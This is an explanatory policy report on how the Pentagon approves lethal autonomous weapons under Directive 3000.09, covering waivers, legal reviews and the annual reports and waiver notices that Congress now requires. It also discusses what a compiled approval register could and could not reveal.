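# Reporting lethal autonomous weapons to Congress: approvals, waivers and classified annexes

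## What is a lethal autonomous weapon, and how does the Pentagon approve one?

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can kill and that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from a human operator. US law requires the Secretary of Defense to report on these weapons every year until the end of 2029 to the congressional defence committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of the House and Senate). The report covers which weapons the department has approved, refused, kept under review or exempted from review by waiver. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. A few senior officials decide whether such a weapon goes ahead, under a policy that the department wrote and can rewrite, so without the reports Congress would depend largely on what the Pentagon chose to disclose. According to the Congressional Research Service's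 *Defense Primer* (2026), senior defence officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States has developed, or is developing, any lethal autonomous weapon.

The policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" ("the Directive"). Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, reissued it on 25 January 2023. The timing of the second version was mainly administrative. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the text, told reporters that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and Breaking Defense quoted him describing the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, so recent documents refer to a Secretary of War.

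### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The categories depend on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the Directive, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". If soldiers launch a drone over a valley to look for a certain model of tank and dive on any that it finds, the drone is autonomous because the soldiers chose the valley and the model but not the particular tank. Under the Directive's glossary, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target, but a model of tank is too general to count as one.

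Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means that they choose their own targets but a person can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An example is a ship's gun that tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one that its users intend to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to an enemy aircraft after a pilot picks the target and launches. Software can find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous because their crews use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are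 in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile could therefore, in principle, be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its crews intend to use it.

A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the approvals that apply to autonomous weapons. This would include a drone that normally waits for its operator to choose targets but is designed to pick its own if the radio link fails.

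The Directive's glossary has no entry for a *lethal* autonomous weapon, and the Directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. The Congressional Research Service primer uses the definition of an autonomous weapon as the definition of a lethal one. It also contrasts these weapons with human-supervised ones, whereas the Directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. The ship's gun is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Directive but not under the primer's wording, although many defensive weapons of that sort are exempt from senior review anyway.

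### What "human judgment" requires

US policy does not ban any of these weapons. Horowitz said in the 2023 briefing that the Directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Some Pentagon leaders have been confused on this point. They read the extra review in the 2012 version as, in effect, a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants much tighter limits, credited the department with taking process seriously but judged the new version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

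The Directive requires designers to build every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". How strict this requirement is depends largely on the word "appropriate", which is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who concludes that the only tanks in a valley are the enemy's and sends the tank-hunting drone there may have exercised appropriate judgment, even if nobody looks at the individual tank before the drone strikes.

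This differs considerably from keeping a "human in the loop", the phrase officials and journalists often use for a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase never appears in the 2012 version of the policy. It does not appear in the 2023 version either. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, a Defense Department official states that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be true of current practice, but it misstates the Directive.

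Practice may also change soon. The same month, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, disclosed an unpublished revision of the military's targeting doctrine. The revision describes today's systems as having a human in the loop, but it anticipates systems in which AI starts the action and people monitor it. It also says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

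### The two-stage senior review

The military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must get any autonomous weapon they want through senior review twice, unless one of the Directive's exemptions applies. Requests go through the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the department's top policy official.

The first review comes before formal development. For the largest programmes, that stage begins at Milestone B, the checkpoint in the Pentagon's purchasing rules where full engineering work starts. For smaller ones, it begins after the preliminary design review. Earlier research needs no approval under the Directive, which Horowitz told reporters does not cover science and technology work. The second review comes before fielding, which means making a weapon available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or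 experiments. This applies whatever the purchasing route, so a prototype that goes to a unit for operations counts as fielded.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
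| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area of attack | The design keeps to what the commander intends, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned manner of use account for it | No separate check |
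| Failure, tampering, hacking | The design addresses and minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
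| Training and controls | No separate check | Training and doctrine are adequate; trained operators can readily understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| Artificial intelligence | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles and responsible-AI strategy | The AI's use will be consistent with both |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

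All three officials must approve a weapon at each stage, so a single refusal stops it. In that case, the flow chart in the Department of Defense text ends with an instruction not to develop or field the weapon. Most of the differences between the columns arise because the left-hand column requires plans and the right-hand column requires proof. The gaps in the right-hand column are less serious than they look, because the Directive's general policy already requires testing to show that a weapon keeps to its intended time and area. The right-hand column covers risk to non-targets only indirectly, through tests for "unintended engagements", a term that includes unacceptable collateral damage.

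The Directive sets no numerical thresholds for these checks, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test runs. Its glossary explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which it distinguishes from achieving the lowest possible risk. In effect, the approvers decide what is acceptable for each weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, but the 2023 version softened this to "sufficient confidence" that they do. The 2023 version also added requirements. Scharre (2023), a line-by-line commentary by Paul Scharre, who led the 2012 drafting group, highlights one for technology and data that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and links it to the opacity of deep learning.

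The AI check is only as firm as the other policies it relies on. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results of a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, which covered officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials told the GAO that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which grew out of its ethics principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches the rest of the department about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, so the survey cannot show that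 any weapon passed senior review improperly. But approvers have to verify monitoring before a weapon is fielded, so it is not reassuring that some project officials did not know whether their systems would be monitored.

An approval can also cover later versions of a weapon. The service needs a new review, at both stages, only when the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The Directive has no test for "substantially", so how officials interpret the word could determine how often software that changes every few weeks is reviewed again.

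The approvers have help from the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which the 2023 version of the Directive created. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the General Counsel (the department's chief lawyer), the chief AI officer, the director of operational testing and four parts of the Joint Staff, including its lawyers. All must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so contractors cannot serve. The group briefs the approvers on the department's interests in a case but approves nothing itself. When a service asks, the group also advises it on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems may come up in that review. The Directive does not require a service to consult the group before concluding that its weapon is exempt.

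### Waivers and the legal review

"In cases of urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review, and the Deputy Secretary alone decides. The Department of Defense's one-sentence waiver provision doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require the review to be held later. Since the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the department has had to notify Congress of each waiver.

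The 2012 version was tighter. It let the Deputy Secretary waive the review's requirements in cases of urgent military operational need, "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 version drops the word "operational" and the exception for legal review. Its waiver covers every requirement in the section on senior review, including the two legal checks at the bottom of the table.

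On a plain reading, the Deputy Secretary can now waive the legal check inside senior review, which was not possible before. In that check, senior officials confirm, in coordination with the General Counsel, that the legal review is complete before the weapon goes forward. The waiver does not extend to the legal review itself. A separate paragraph requires the services to ensure that lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the services intend to acquire or modify, to check that it is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. That requirement also rests on two other directives, one on acquisition and one on the law of war. It is unclear whether the drafters intended to make the check waivable, a change that seems somewhat larger than "minor clarifications" suggests.

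The services' own legal reviews may also be getting faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that calls for lawyers to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

### The order to rewrite the Directive

Everything above describes the 2023 version of the Directive, which should have been updated by now. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. Section 3(a) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive and required a review every year after that. Horowitz, by then out of government, told Breaking Defense that the department had already announced an update and that he saw more continuity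 than change in the memorandum. In the same article Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the deadline tight.

Outsiders gave the drafters differing advice on how to define these weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the definition of a weapon should include the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, not just the drone or missile. That would be a large change, because the Directive now excludes anything that is not itself a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended keeping the existing categories and tightening them. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked among other things whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on these weapons, had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. Gallego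 had received no answer when NOTUS reported on the letter about a week later.

There was no public sign of a new version of the Directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. On 13 August, the Department of War's online list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the Directive with its January 2023 date and no changes, but that was three weeks before the update was due. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the Directive within 30 days, describing the change and giving the reasons for it. There is no public sign of such a notice either.

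The most likely explanation is that the rewrite is late. But the department could have issued an update without publishing it. Its list of directives includes some that can be opened only with a department login certificate, and one whose title is classified. It also revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. If it has done the same here, the defence committees should know, and the officials approving weapons would be working from rules that outsiders cannot read.

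## What must the Pentagon report to the defence committees?

Congress has created three reporting duties related to the Directive, one in each of the defence authorization acts for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Secretary of Defense must brief the defence committees when the department changes the Directive, send them a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons, and notify them of each waiver. None of these laws requires the department to publish anything.

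| | Change to the Directive | Section 1066 report | Waiver notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 251, fiscal 2024 act | Section 1066, fiscal 2025 act | Section 1061, fiscal 2026 act, now 10 U.S.C. 130g |
| Trigger | Any modification | The calendar | Any waiver under the Directive |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | 31 December each year, starting in 2025 | 30 days after the waiver |
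| Contents | What changed and why | Lists of weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved | Rationale, description of the weapon or technology, expected duration |
| Form | Briefing, with no rule on classification | Unclassified report; classified annex optional | Unclassified written notice; classified annex optional |
| End date | None | 31 December 2029 | None |

### Briefings on changes to the Directive

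Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who was then in the House, proposed the briefing requirement in June 2023, about five months after Hicks reissued the Directive. His amendment is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023), a batch of several dozen amendments for members to vote on together. The requirement became law that December as the U.S. Congress's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) quoted the final wording, which follows Kim's.

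The Congressional Research Service summarises section 251 as a duty to "notify" the committees, but the text sets the looser requirement of a briefing. Officials can brief the committees orally and behind closed doors, and section 251 has no clause on classification. A briefing may leave no document for outsiders to request, so the lack of any public record of one in 2026 is only weak evidence that the Directive is unchanged.

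Section 251 also refers to Directive 3000.09 only by number, whereas the two later laws add "or any successor". If the department replaced the Directive with a document that had a different number, an official could argue that nobody had modified Directive 3000.09. That argument would be weak, since replacing a policy changes it more than editing it does.

Kim gave some of the reasons in the same batch, in proposed wording for the committee's report on the bill. Such a report instructs the department but is not part of the statute. Under Kim's wording, the committee would have praised the department for updating the Directive but warned that the legal implications of lethal autonomy "may require stricter scrutiny" because the technology was advancing quickly. The committee would also have directed the Under Secretary for Policy to report by the end of January 2024 on how existing law governs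 these weapons, including who is accountable when they use force.

### The four lists in the annual report

Section 251 covers the rules but not the decisions officials make under them. In May 2024 Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, offered an amendment in the House Armed Services Committee (2024) that would have covered those decisions in some detail. The final law, the U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, keeps the amendment's title and structure but drops much of its content, and requires four lists.

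| List | Dates required? | Added by the fiscal 2026 act | In Jacobs's draft but not in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that senior defence officials have approved for use | Yes | Nothing | How the military has deployed or will deploy them; whether they worked as intended |
| Weapons with a waiver of senior review | Yes | Waivers of any legal review | How the military has deployed or will deploy them; whether they worked as intended |
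| Weapons under review | No | Legal reviews in progress | Pending requests for waivers |
| Weapons not approved during review | No | Weapons not approved during legal review | Refused requests for waivers; reasons for refusals |

The list of weapons under review does not have to include dates, so a committee member might not be able to tell whether a weapon has been under review for a month or three years. Earlier reports might help, but only if they listed the weapon.

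The Pentagon does not have to give dates or reasons in its list of refusals. The list would therefore not distinguish a weapon that the lawyers considered unlawful from one that needed more testing, although the service could probably complete the testing and might not be able to make the weapon lawful. It is also unclear what counts as a refusal. A service might withdraw a weapon because it expects a "no", or the approvers might send it back for more work. The department could argue either way about whether such a weapon was "not approved during review".

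Neither Section 1066 nor the Directive defines "lethal autonomous weapon system", so the department has some discretion over which weapons to include on the lists.

### Why the lists leave out deployment

None of the four lists in section 1066 requires the department to disclose whether any unit has a weapon, where the weapon is or whether anyone has used it, although the section's title and opening clause both refer to "approval and deployment". Even an approval for fielding shows only that a service may give the weapon to its units, which it might not do for years, or ever.

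The mismatch comes from changes to Jacobs's draft, which required a description of how approved or waived weapons "have been, are being, or will be deployed" and whether they had operated as intended. The final law dropped those descriptions but kept the title.

The Pentagon would probably comply with the law by sending only the four lists. Lawyers often treat deleted wording as a sign that the legislature decided against it, and here the deletion is easy to see. The committees could still argue that they are entitled to deployment information, because the law calls for a "comprehensive report" on approval and deployment, and the four lists are only what that report must include.

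It is not clear who removed the descriptions, or why. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*, leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees negotiated the final text without a formal conference committee and announced their agreement on 7 December 2024. If they gave a reason, it is most likely in the explanatory statement in the Congressional Record of 10 December. They may have thought deployments too sensitive to report, but that seems a better reason to put the details in a classified annex, which Jacobs's draft already allowed, than to drop them. The public might have learned little from the descriptions, but the committees lost a right to information they could have read in secret.

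Some of the other changes to the draft did little harm. Jacobs gave the duty to the President, while the law gives it to the Secretary of Defense, whose department makes the decisions anyway. In the final version, the lists of approvals and waivers cover decisions under the Directive and any successor document, which is probably an improvement. Jacobs's lists covered decisions under policies in effect on the date of the report, which might have excluded decisions under a policy that the department had since replaced.

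### Approvals that the reports can miss

The list of approvals covers weapons that senior officials have approved "for use by the United States military". Only the approval before fielding is clearly an approval for use, so the department could omit approvals for formal development.

Suppose the tank-hunting drone was in its first review in December 2025, officials cleared it for development in March 2026, and they approve it for fielding in November 2028 after a six-month second review. The first report would list the drone as under review. If the department counts only fielding approvals, the reports for 2026 and 2027 could then omit it, because it would have no approval for use and no review in progress at the end of either year. A committee member might reasonably conclude that the service had dropped it. The drone would reappear in the report for 2028, when it was ready for operational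 units and Congress had largely lost the chance to influence its design.

The department could also read the phrase broadly, since a development approval is a step towards use and the law calls for a "comprehensive list". This reading would be more useful to Congress, but the narrow one fits the words better. The committees could settle this by asking the department which reading it follows.

The first report must cover "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", so the Secretary can decide whether it includes older approvals. Jacobs's draft also required all relevant periods but did not leave the Secretary to determine them. A full account would go back to the original Directive of 2012, but a Secretary could decide that only the period since the 2023 reissue is relevant, and the law does not require an explanation. Later reports would then also omit any approvals made between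 2012 and the reissue, because each covers only the time since the previous report.

Dividing up the time this way means that a late report does not create a gap. If the department sends one report four months late, the period covered by the next begins four months later. But it also means that no single report has to give the current position. A reader needs all of them, and even a full set might be out of date, since the law does not require the department to report that it has withdrawn an approval or retired a weapon.

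The duty to report "shall terminate on December 31, 2029", the same day the fifth report would be due. The Congressional Research Service describes the reports as annual "through" that date, which suggests five. But the Pentagon could submit only four and argue that its duty had ended before it missed the fifth deadline. If that argument succeeded, decisions from 2029 might never appear in a section 1066 report. Congress can avoid the problem by extending the requirement, a possibility DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* mentioned when the final bill came out.

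### Notice of each waiver

In July 2025, Jacobs returned to the subject with an amendment directing the Secretary to notify Congress of any waiver under the Directive. The amendment, included in the House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #2* (2025), appears to be the origin of section 1061. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

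The new duty is permanent law, set out in section 130g of title 10 of the US Code, *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*. The Secretary must give the committees the rationale for each waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's expected duration. Of the three duties, only this one requires the department to justify a decision about a particular weapon. It is also broader than the waiver list in the section 1066 report, because it applies to any waiver under the Directive, including one for a non-lethal weapon.

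The committees hear about a waiver only after the Deputy Secretary has granted it, too late to prevent it. If the Deputy Secretary waived senior review for a drone on 1 March, the notice would be due by 31 March. Since waivers are for urgent military need, troops could well be using the drone by then. Congress could still object or cut off money for the weapon.

The duration requirement is useful because the Directive sets no expiry date for waivers. But the law requires only an anticipated duration, so a notice giving the duration as "indefinite" might be enough. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on the fiscal 2026 act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), points out that the department does not have to tell the committees when a waiver lasts longer than expected. A waiver expected to last six months could run for three years without a second notice. It might not appear in later annual reports,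 since those cover only the time since the previous report. The commentary recommends requiring an update whenever the department extends a waiver, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. These updates would add little to the department's paperwork.

Section 130g does not expressly cover waivers granted before it became law. The first section 1066 report should include those waivers and their dates, though not necessarily the reasons for them, if the Secretary treated the years in question as relevant.

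### How legal reviews entered the annual report

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* also adds a few words about legal review to three of the four lists. The change to the waiver list matters because the Deputy Secretary can apparently waive the legal check within senior review. If the Deputy Secretary does so for a lethal autonomous weapon, the weapon now clearly belongs on that list.

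The effect on the other two lists is harder to judge. Both already covered "review" under the Directive, which arguably included legal review, so the new words may only confirm what the law meant. If they do widen the lists, they could add weapons that are exempt from senior review but still need a legal review. The committees might then see an exempt weapon listed while lawyers were examining it but never see it among the approvals, because Congress left that list unchanged and it covers only weapons that "senior defense officials" have approved.

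Trump signed the changes 13 days before the first section 1066 report was due, which left the department little time to adjust. The services, which are responsible for getting the legal reviews done, may not have been keeping a central record of them.

Neither of Jacobs's reporting proposals gives reasons in its text or summary, but another of her proposals, from July 2025, hints at one motive. It appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *CHM En Bloc 3* (2025) and requests a briefing on how the department ensures that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force. Secrecy about the review process was probably another motive. When the fiscal 2025 bill came out, DefenseScoop described Pentagon officials as "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through review and what the outcomes were.

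### What happens if a report is late

None of the three laws sets a penalty for a late or missing report. In the same batch as Jacobs's 2024 amendment, Mark Alford, a Missouri Republican, proposed one for a different report. He wanted to withhold a quarter of the Air Force Secretary's official travel budget until the Air Force delivered a report on its fighter fleet that the previous year's act had required. Section 1066 has no such provision, so if a report does not arrive, the committees must decide whether to write letters, hold hearings or put a penalty in the next defence authorization act.

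## What would a complete approval register show?

No single section 1066 report has to give the current position, but a reader who had all of them and the waiver notifications could compile an approval register, a running record of what had happened to each weapon. No public register of this kind is known to exist. Its contents would be the most that anyone could learn from these laws, even if the department complied with them perfectly.

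### How the documents fit together

The register would list each weapon with its current status. Most weapons would first appear as "under review" and change to "approved", "refused" or "waived" in a later report. A weapon would first appear with the decision already made if officials began and finished its review between two reports, or if the Deputy Secretary waived senior review before the weapon had been listed as under review.

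None of these outcomes has to be final. An approved weapon can return to review after a major change, and a waived one could go through senior review later. The Directive does not prevent a service from fixing a refused weapon and resubmitting it.

Waiver notifications would make the register more current, since the committees might otherwise not hear about a January waiver until the end of December. Readers could also use the expected duration in each notice to know when to follow up. If that period had ended and the December report showed no review of the weapon, a committee member with a register would know to ask whether the waiver was still in force.

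Readers would have to match entries by name, because section 1066 does not require the department to give each weapon a fixed number. If a service renamed a drone, the register would seem to lose one weapon and gain another. One approval can also cover several versions of a weapon, and the lists do not have to specify which version the officials reviewed.

### Checking that the lists add up

A reader can test whether two successive reports are consistent by tracking the number of weapons under review:

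Pending at year end = pending at start + new entries − decisions − systems that drop out

Decisions are approvals, refusals and waivers. New entries include weapons that return to review after a major change and weapons that enter and leave review within the same year. A weapon drops out if it leaves the list of weapons under review and no report gives a decision on it.

The reports list the pending weapons and the decisions. Readers have to find the new entries and drop-outs by comparing the names in one report with those in the next. The check therefore requires at least two reports, and the second is not due until 31 December 2026.

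It also depends on how the department reads the law. The U.S. Congress text calls for a list of weapons that "are undergoing review", which suggests a snapshot on the report's date, but it also says that each list relates to the whole period the report covers. If the department listed every weapon under review at any time in the year, a weapon approved in June would be on two lists, and the reader would have to take it off the pending one before doing the sum.

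### An invented example

The weapons in this example are invented. For simplicity, each has one review instead of two, and the list of weapons under review shows a single point in time.

| Weapon | Report 1 | Report 2 | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approved | Absent | Probably still approved |
| B | Approved | Absent | Probably still approved |
| C | Waived | Absent | The waiver may or may not still be in force |
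| D | Under review | Approved | The review ended in approval |
| E | Under review | Under review | No decision yet |
| F | Under review | Absent | It left review without a reported decision |
| G | Refused | Absent | No sign of a second attempt |
| H | Absent | Under review | It entered review after report 1 |

Three weapons (D, E and F) were pending at the start. H joined them, officials decided on D, and F dropped out, which leaves two, E and H. The reports are consistent as long as the reader counts F as a drop-out.

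A committee member should be most curious about F. The service may have withdrawn it, perhaps because it expected a refusal, or relabelled it as a type of weapon exempt from senior review. Or the department may have left it out of the report, by mistake or on purpose.

With real weapons, the explanation could be more innocent. F might have passed its first review, and a department that listed only fielding approvals would then leave it out. Or H might be F under a new name.

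The committee cannot tell from the register which of these explanations is correct, but it can identify a specific weapon to ask about, and the department should be able to answer fairly easily. If the service decided that F was exempt, for example, a document should record that decision, because the Department of Defense text calls for one before formal development and another before fielding.

### Names, counts and full secrecy

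Now suppose that the unclassified reports give only the number of weapons on each list. Report 1 has two approved, one waived, three under review and one refused. Report 2 has one approved and two under review. The counts don't show that F has gone and H is new. Because one approved and two under review add up to the three weapons previously pending, a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that officials approved one of those three and are still considering the other two.

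Counts show only the difference between new entries and drop-outs. Here, 2 = 3 + new entries − 1 − drop-outs, so the two unknowns must be equal, but both could be zero, one or more. The published figures would be the same even if all three original weapons had disappeared without a decision and three new ones had taken their places.

If the department also reported how many weapons entered review during the year, a reader could calculate how many dropped out: 3 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 1. The reader would know that one weapon had dropped out, but not that it was F.

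The US courts already publish this kind of figure about secret decisions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules, mostly in secret, on US government requests for intelligence surveillance. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* gives the number of applications submitted to the court and how many it granted, modified or denied. Section 1066 does not require the number of submissions to be reported.

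The department could also put all four lists in the classified annex. It would still have to send an unclassified report, but that might be little more than a cover page. The public would learn nothing about the eight weapons, not even how many there were. Committee members who could read the annex would have the same register as before.

The choice between names, counts and full secrecy therefore matters much more to outsiders than to the committees, at least if committee members read the annex. Even an unclassified list of names would help outsiders only if somebody published it.

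Outsiders would also have trouble if the department changed its approach from one year to the next. If it named F in the unclassified part of report 1 and moved it to the annex in report 2, a public reader couldn't tell whether the service had withdrawn the weapon. A note giving the number of weapons in the annex would reduce the confusion.

### What the approval and waiver rates would mean

In the example, officials completed reviews of weapons A, B, D and G and approved all but G, an approval rate of 75%. Weapon C was cleared by waiver, so one in four of the weapons cleared to go ahead had a waiver instead of an approval.

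These percentages accurately describe what happened, but they are poor evidence of how strict the officials are. If the officials had refused D, the approval rate would have been 50%. If decisions are independent, officials who approve half of all weapons would approve at least three out of four about 31% of the time, and officials who approve 95% would refuse at least one out of four about 19% of the time. The record in the example would not be very surprising from either group.

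Trends are even less reliable. The share of weapons going ahead by waiver falls from one in three in report 1 to zero in report 2, but this is weak evidence of better discipline, because report 1 had only one waiver and only one weapon was cleared in the second year.

The approval rate also depends on how withdrawals are counted. If the service withdrew F because the approvers had made clear they would refuse it, three out of five would be a fairer rate than three out of four.

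Real weapons normally need two approvals, so a reader would need to know which approvals the department counts before comparing its approval rate with anything else. Suppose ten weapons enter the first review, eight pass, and six of those pass the second. Officials have then completed 18 reviews and given 14 approvals, a rate of 78%. But if the department lists only approvals for fielding, a reader would see six approvals and four refusals, a rate of 60%.

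The numbers may not stay small. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who chairs an Armed Services subcommittee, told a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026 that the Pentagon wanted to raise the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027. The Cipher Brief reported her remarks in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The increase would probably mean more reviews, but not in proportion to the money, since a register has one entry for each type of weapon, however many the Pentagon buys.

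The rules may also change between reports. Emil Michael, who is one of the approvers as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told Ernst at the same hearing that the Directive "absolutely needs updating". He expected the policy to change more often than it had in the past. If a new version exempted a whole class of weapons, the number of reviews would fall even if the services were building just as many weapons. The committees could allow for this because the department has to brief them on changes to the Directive, but outsiders could do so only if the department published the new version.

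### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

If the register eventually contained 50 completed reviews and 48 approvals, the small number of cases would no longer be much of an obstacle to judging the review process, but it would still be unclear whether the process was any good.

A rate like that could come from effective earlier screening. The Directive tells the services to consider supporting only weapons that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with its standards. A service can also ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group to identify likely problems before it submits a weapon. If this screening works well, the three approvers never see the bad proposals and should approve most of the rest, but the rate would look the same if they barely read the files.

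The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court faced the same question in 2013, when critics called it a rubber stamp because it approved about 99% of wiretap applications. Its *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* explained that this figure left out applications that the government changed before final submission or never finally submitted, often after a hint that a judge would refuse them. The court had only recently begun to count the changes. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of the matters before it involved substantive changes to the information the government provided or the powers the court granted.

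This is fairly good evidence that the judges were reading the applications. It is weaker evidence that they were strict enough, since a substantive change can still leave the government with most of what it wanted. A Connecticut Public (2013) story about the letter noted that the court could also be accused of operating "hand in glove" with the government's lawyers. Close contact before submission can improve an application but also make the reviewers less independent.

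Senior review has both features, since the working group helps the services as well as the approvers. The equivalent of the court's 24.4% would be the share of weapons that a service had to change to win approval. Section 1066 does not require that figure. If 48 of 50 weapons passed and 20 of them had needed significant changes, the review would look much more serious than if none had.

### What even a complete register would leave out

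Even if the department named every weapon and sent every report on time, the lists would still lack a lot of information. Waiver notifications fill only a few of the gaps, and only for weapons with waivers.

| Missing from the lists | Do waiver notifications fill the gap? |
|---|---|
| Time in review | No |
| Reasons for refusal | No, although they give the reasons for waivers |
| Conditions on approval | No, although they give a waiver's expected duration |
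| Numbers fielded | Not required |
| Places of use | Not required |
| Test results | Not required |
| Incidents | Not required |

A notice might still include some of the information in the "not required" rows. It would be hard to explain an urgent military need without some reference to where the need is, but the department could satisfy the law with a fairly general explanation.

A reader could estimate the time in review, because the lists give approval dates, though not submission dates. Suppose that the two reports in the example came out on 31 December 2025 and 31 December 2026, and that officials approve H on 1 June 2027. H was absent from the first report and under review in the second, so its review began in 2026 and lasted between five and 17 months. For D, which was already under review in the first report, the reader can work out only a minimum. One extra column, for submission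 dates, would let the reader calculate both exactly.

The lack of reasons for refusals is harder to work around. The department is able to record them. Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which covers other kinds of approval, requires a signed explanation for any rejected request, according to ExecutiveGov. If an official has not responded within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office. Hegseth has since reissued the guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If the department kept similar records for senior review, it could add a short reason to each refusal with little extra work.

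Under the same memorandum, officials should give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. If the senior approvers did this for an autonomous weapon, the register might show only "approved" and a date, so a six-month approval for use at sea would look the same as a permanent approval for use anywhere.

Even an ordinary approval has limits, and under the Directive, commanders must use a weapon consistently with its approval. Someone who knew only the weapon's name and approval date could not tell whether a unit was staying within those limits. A drone approved for hunting ships in open water poses very different risks from one approved for hunting vehicles in a town.

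The department should have much of the missing information on performance. The Directive provides for collecting data after a weapon's first operational tests, and for further testing when engineers change it. The department does not have to include any of the results in a section 1066 report.

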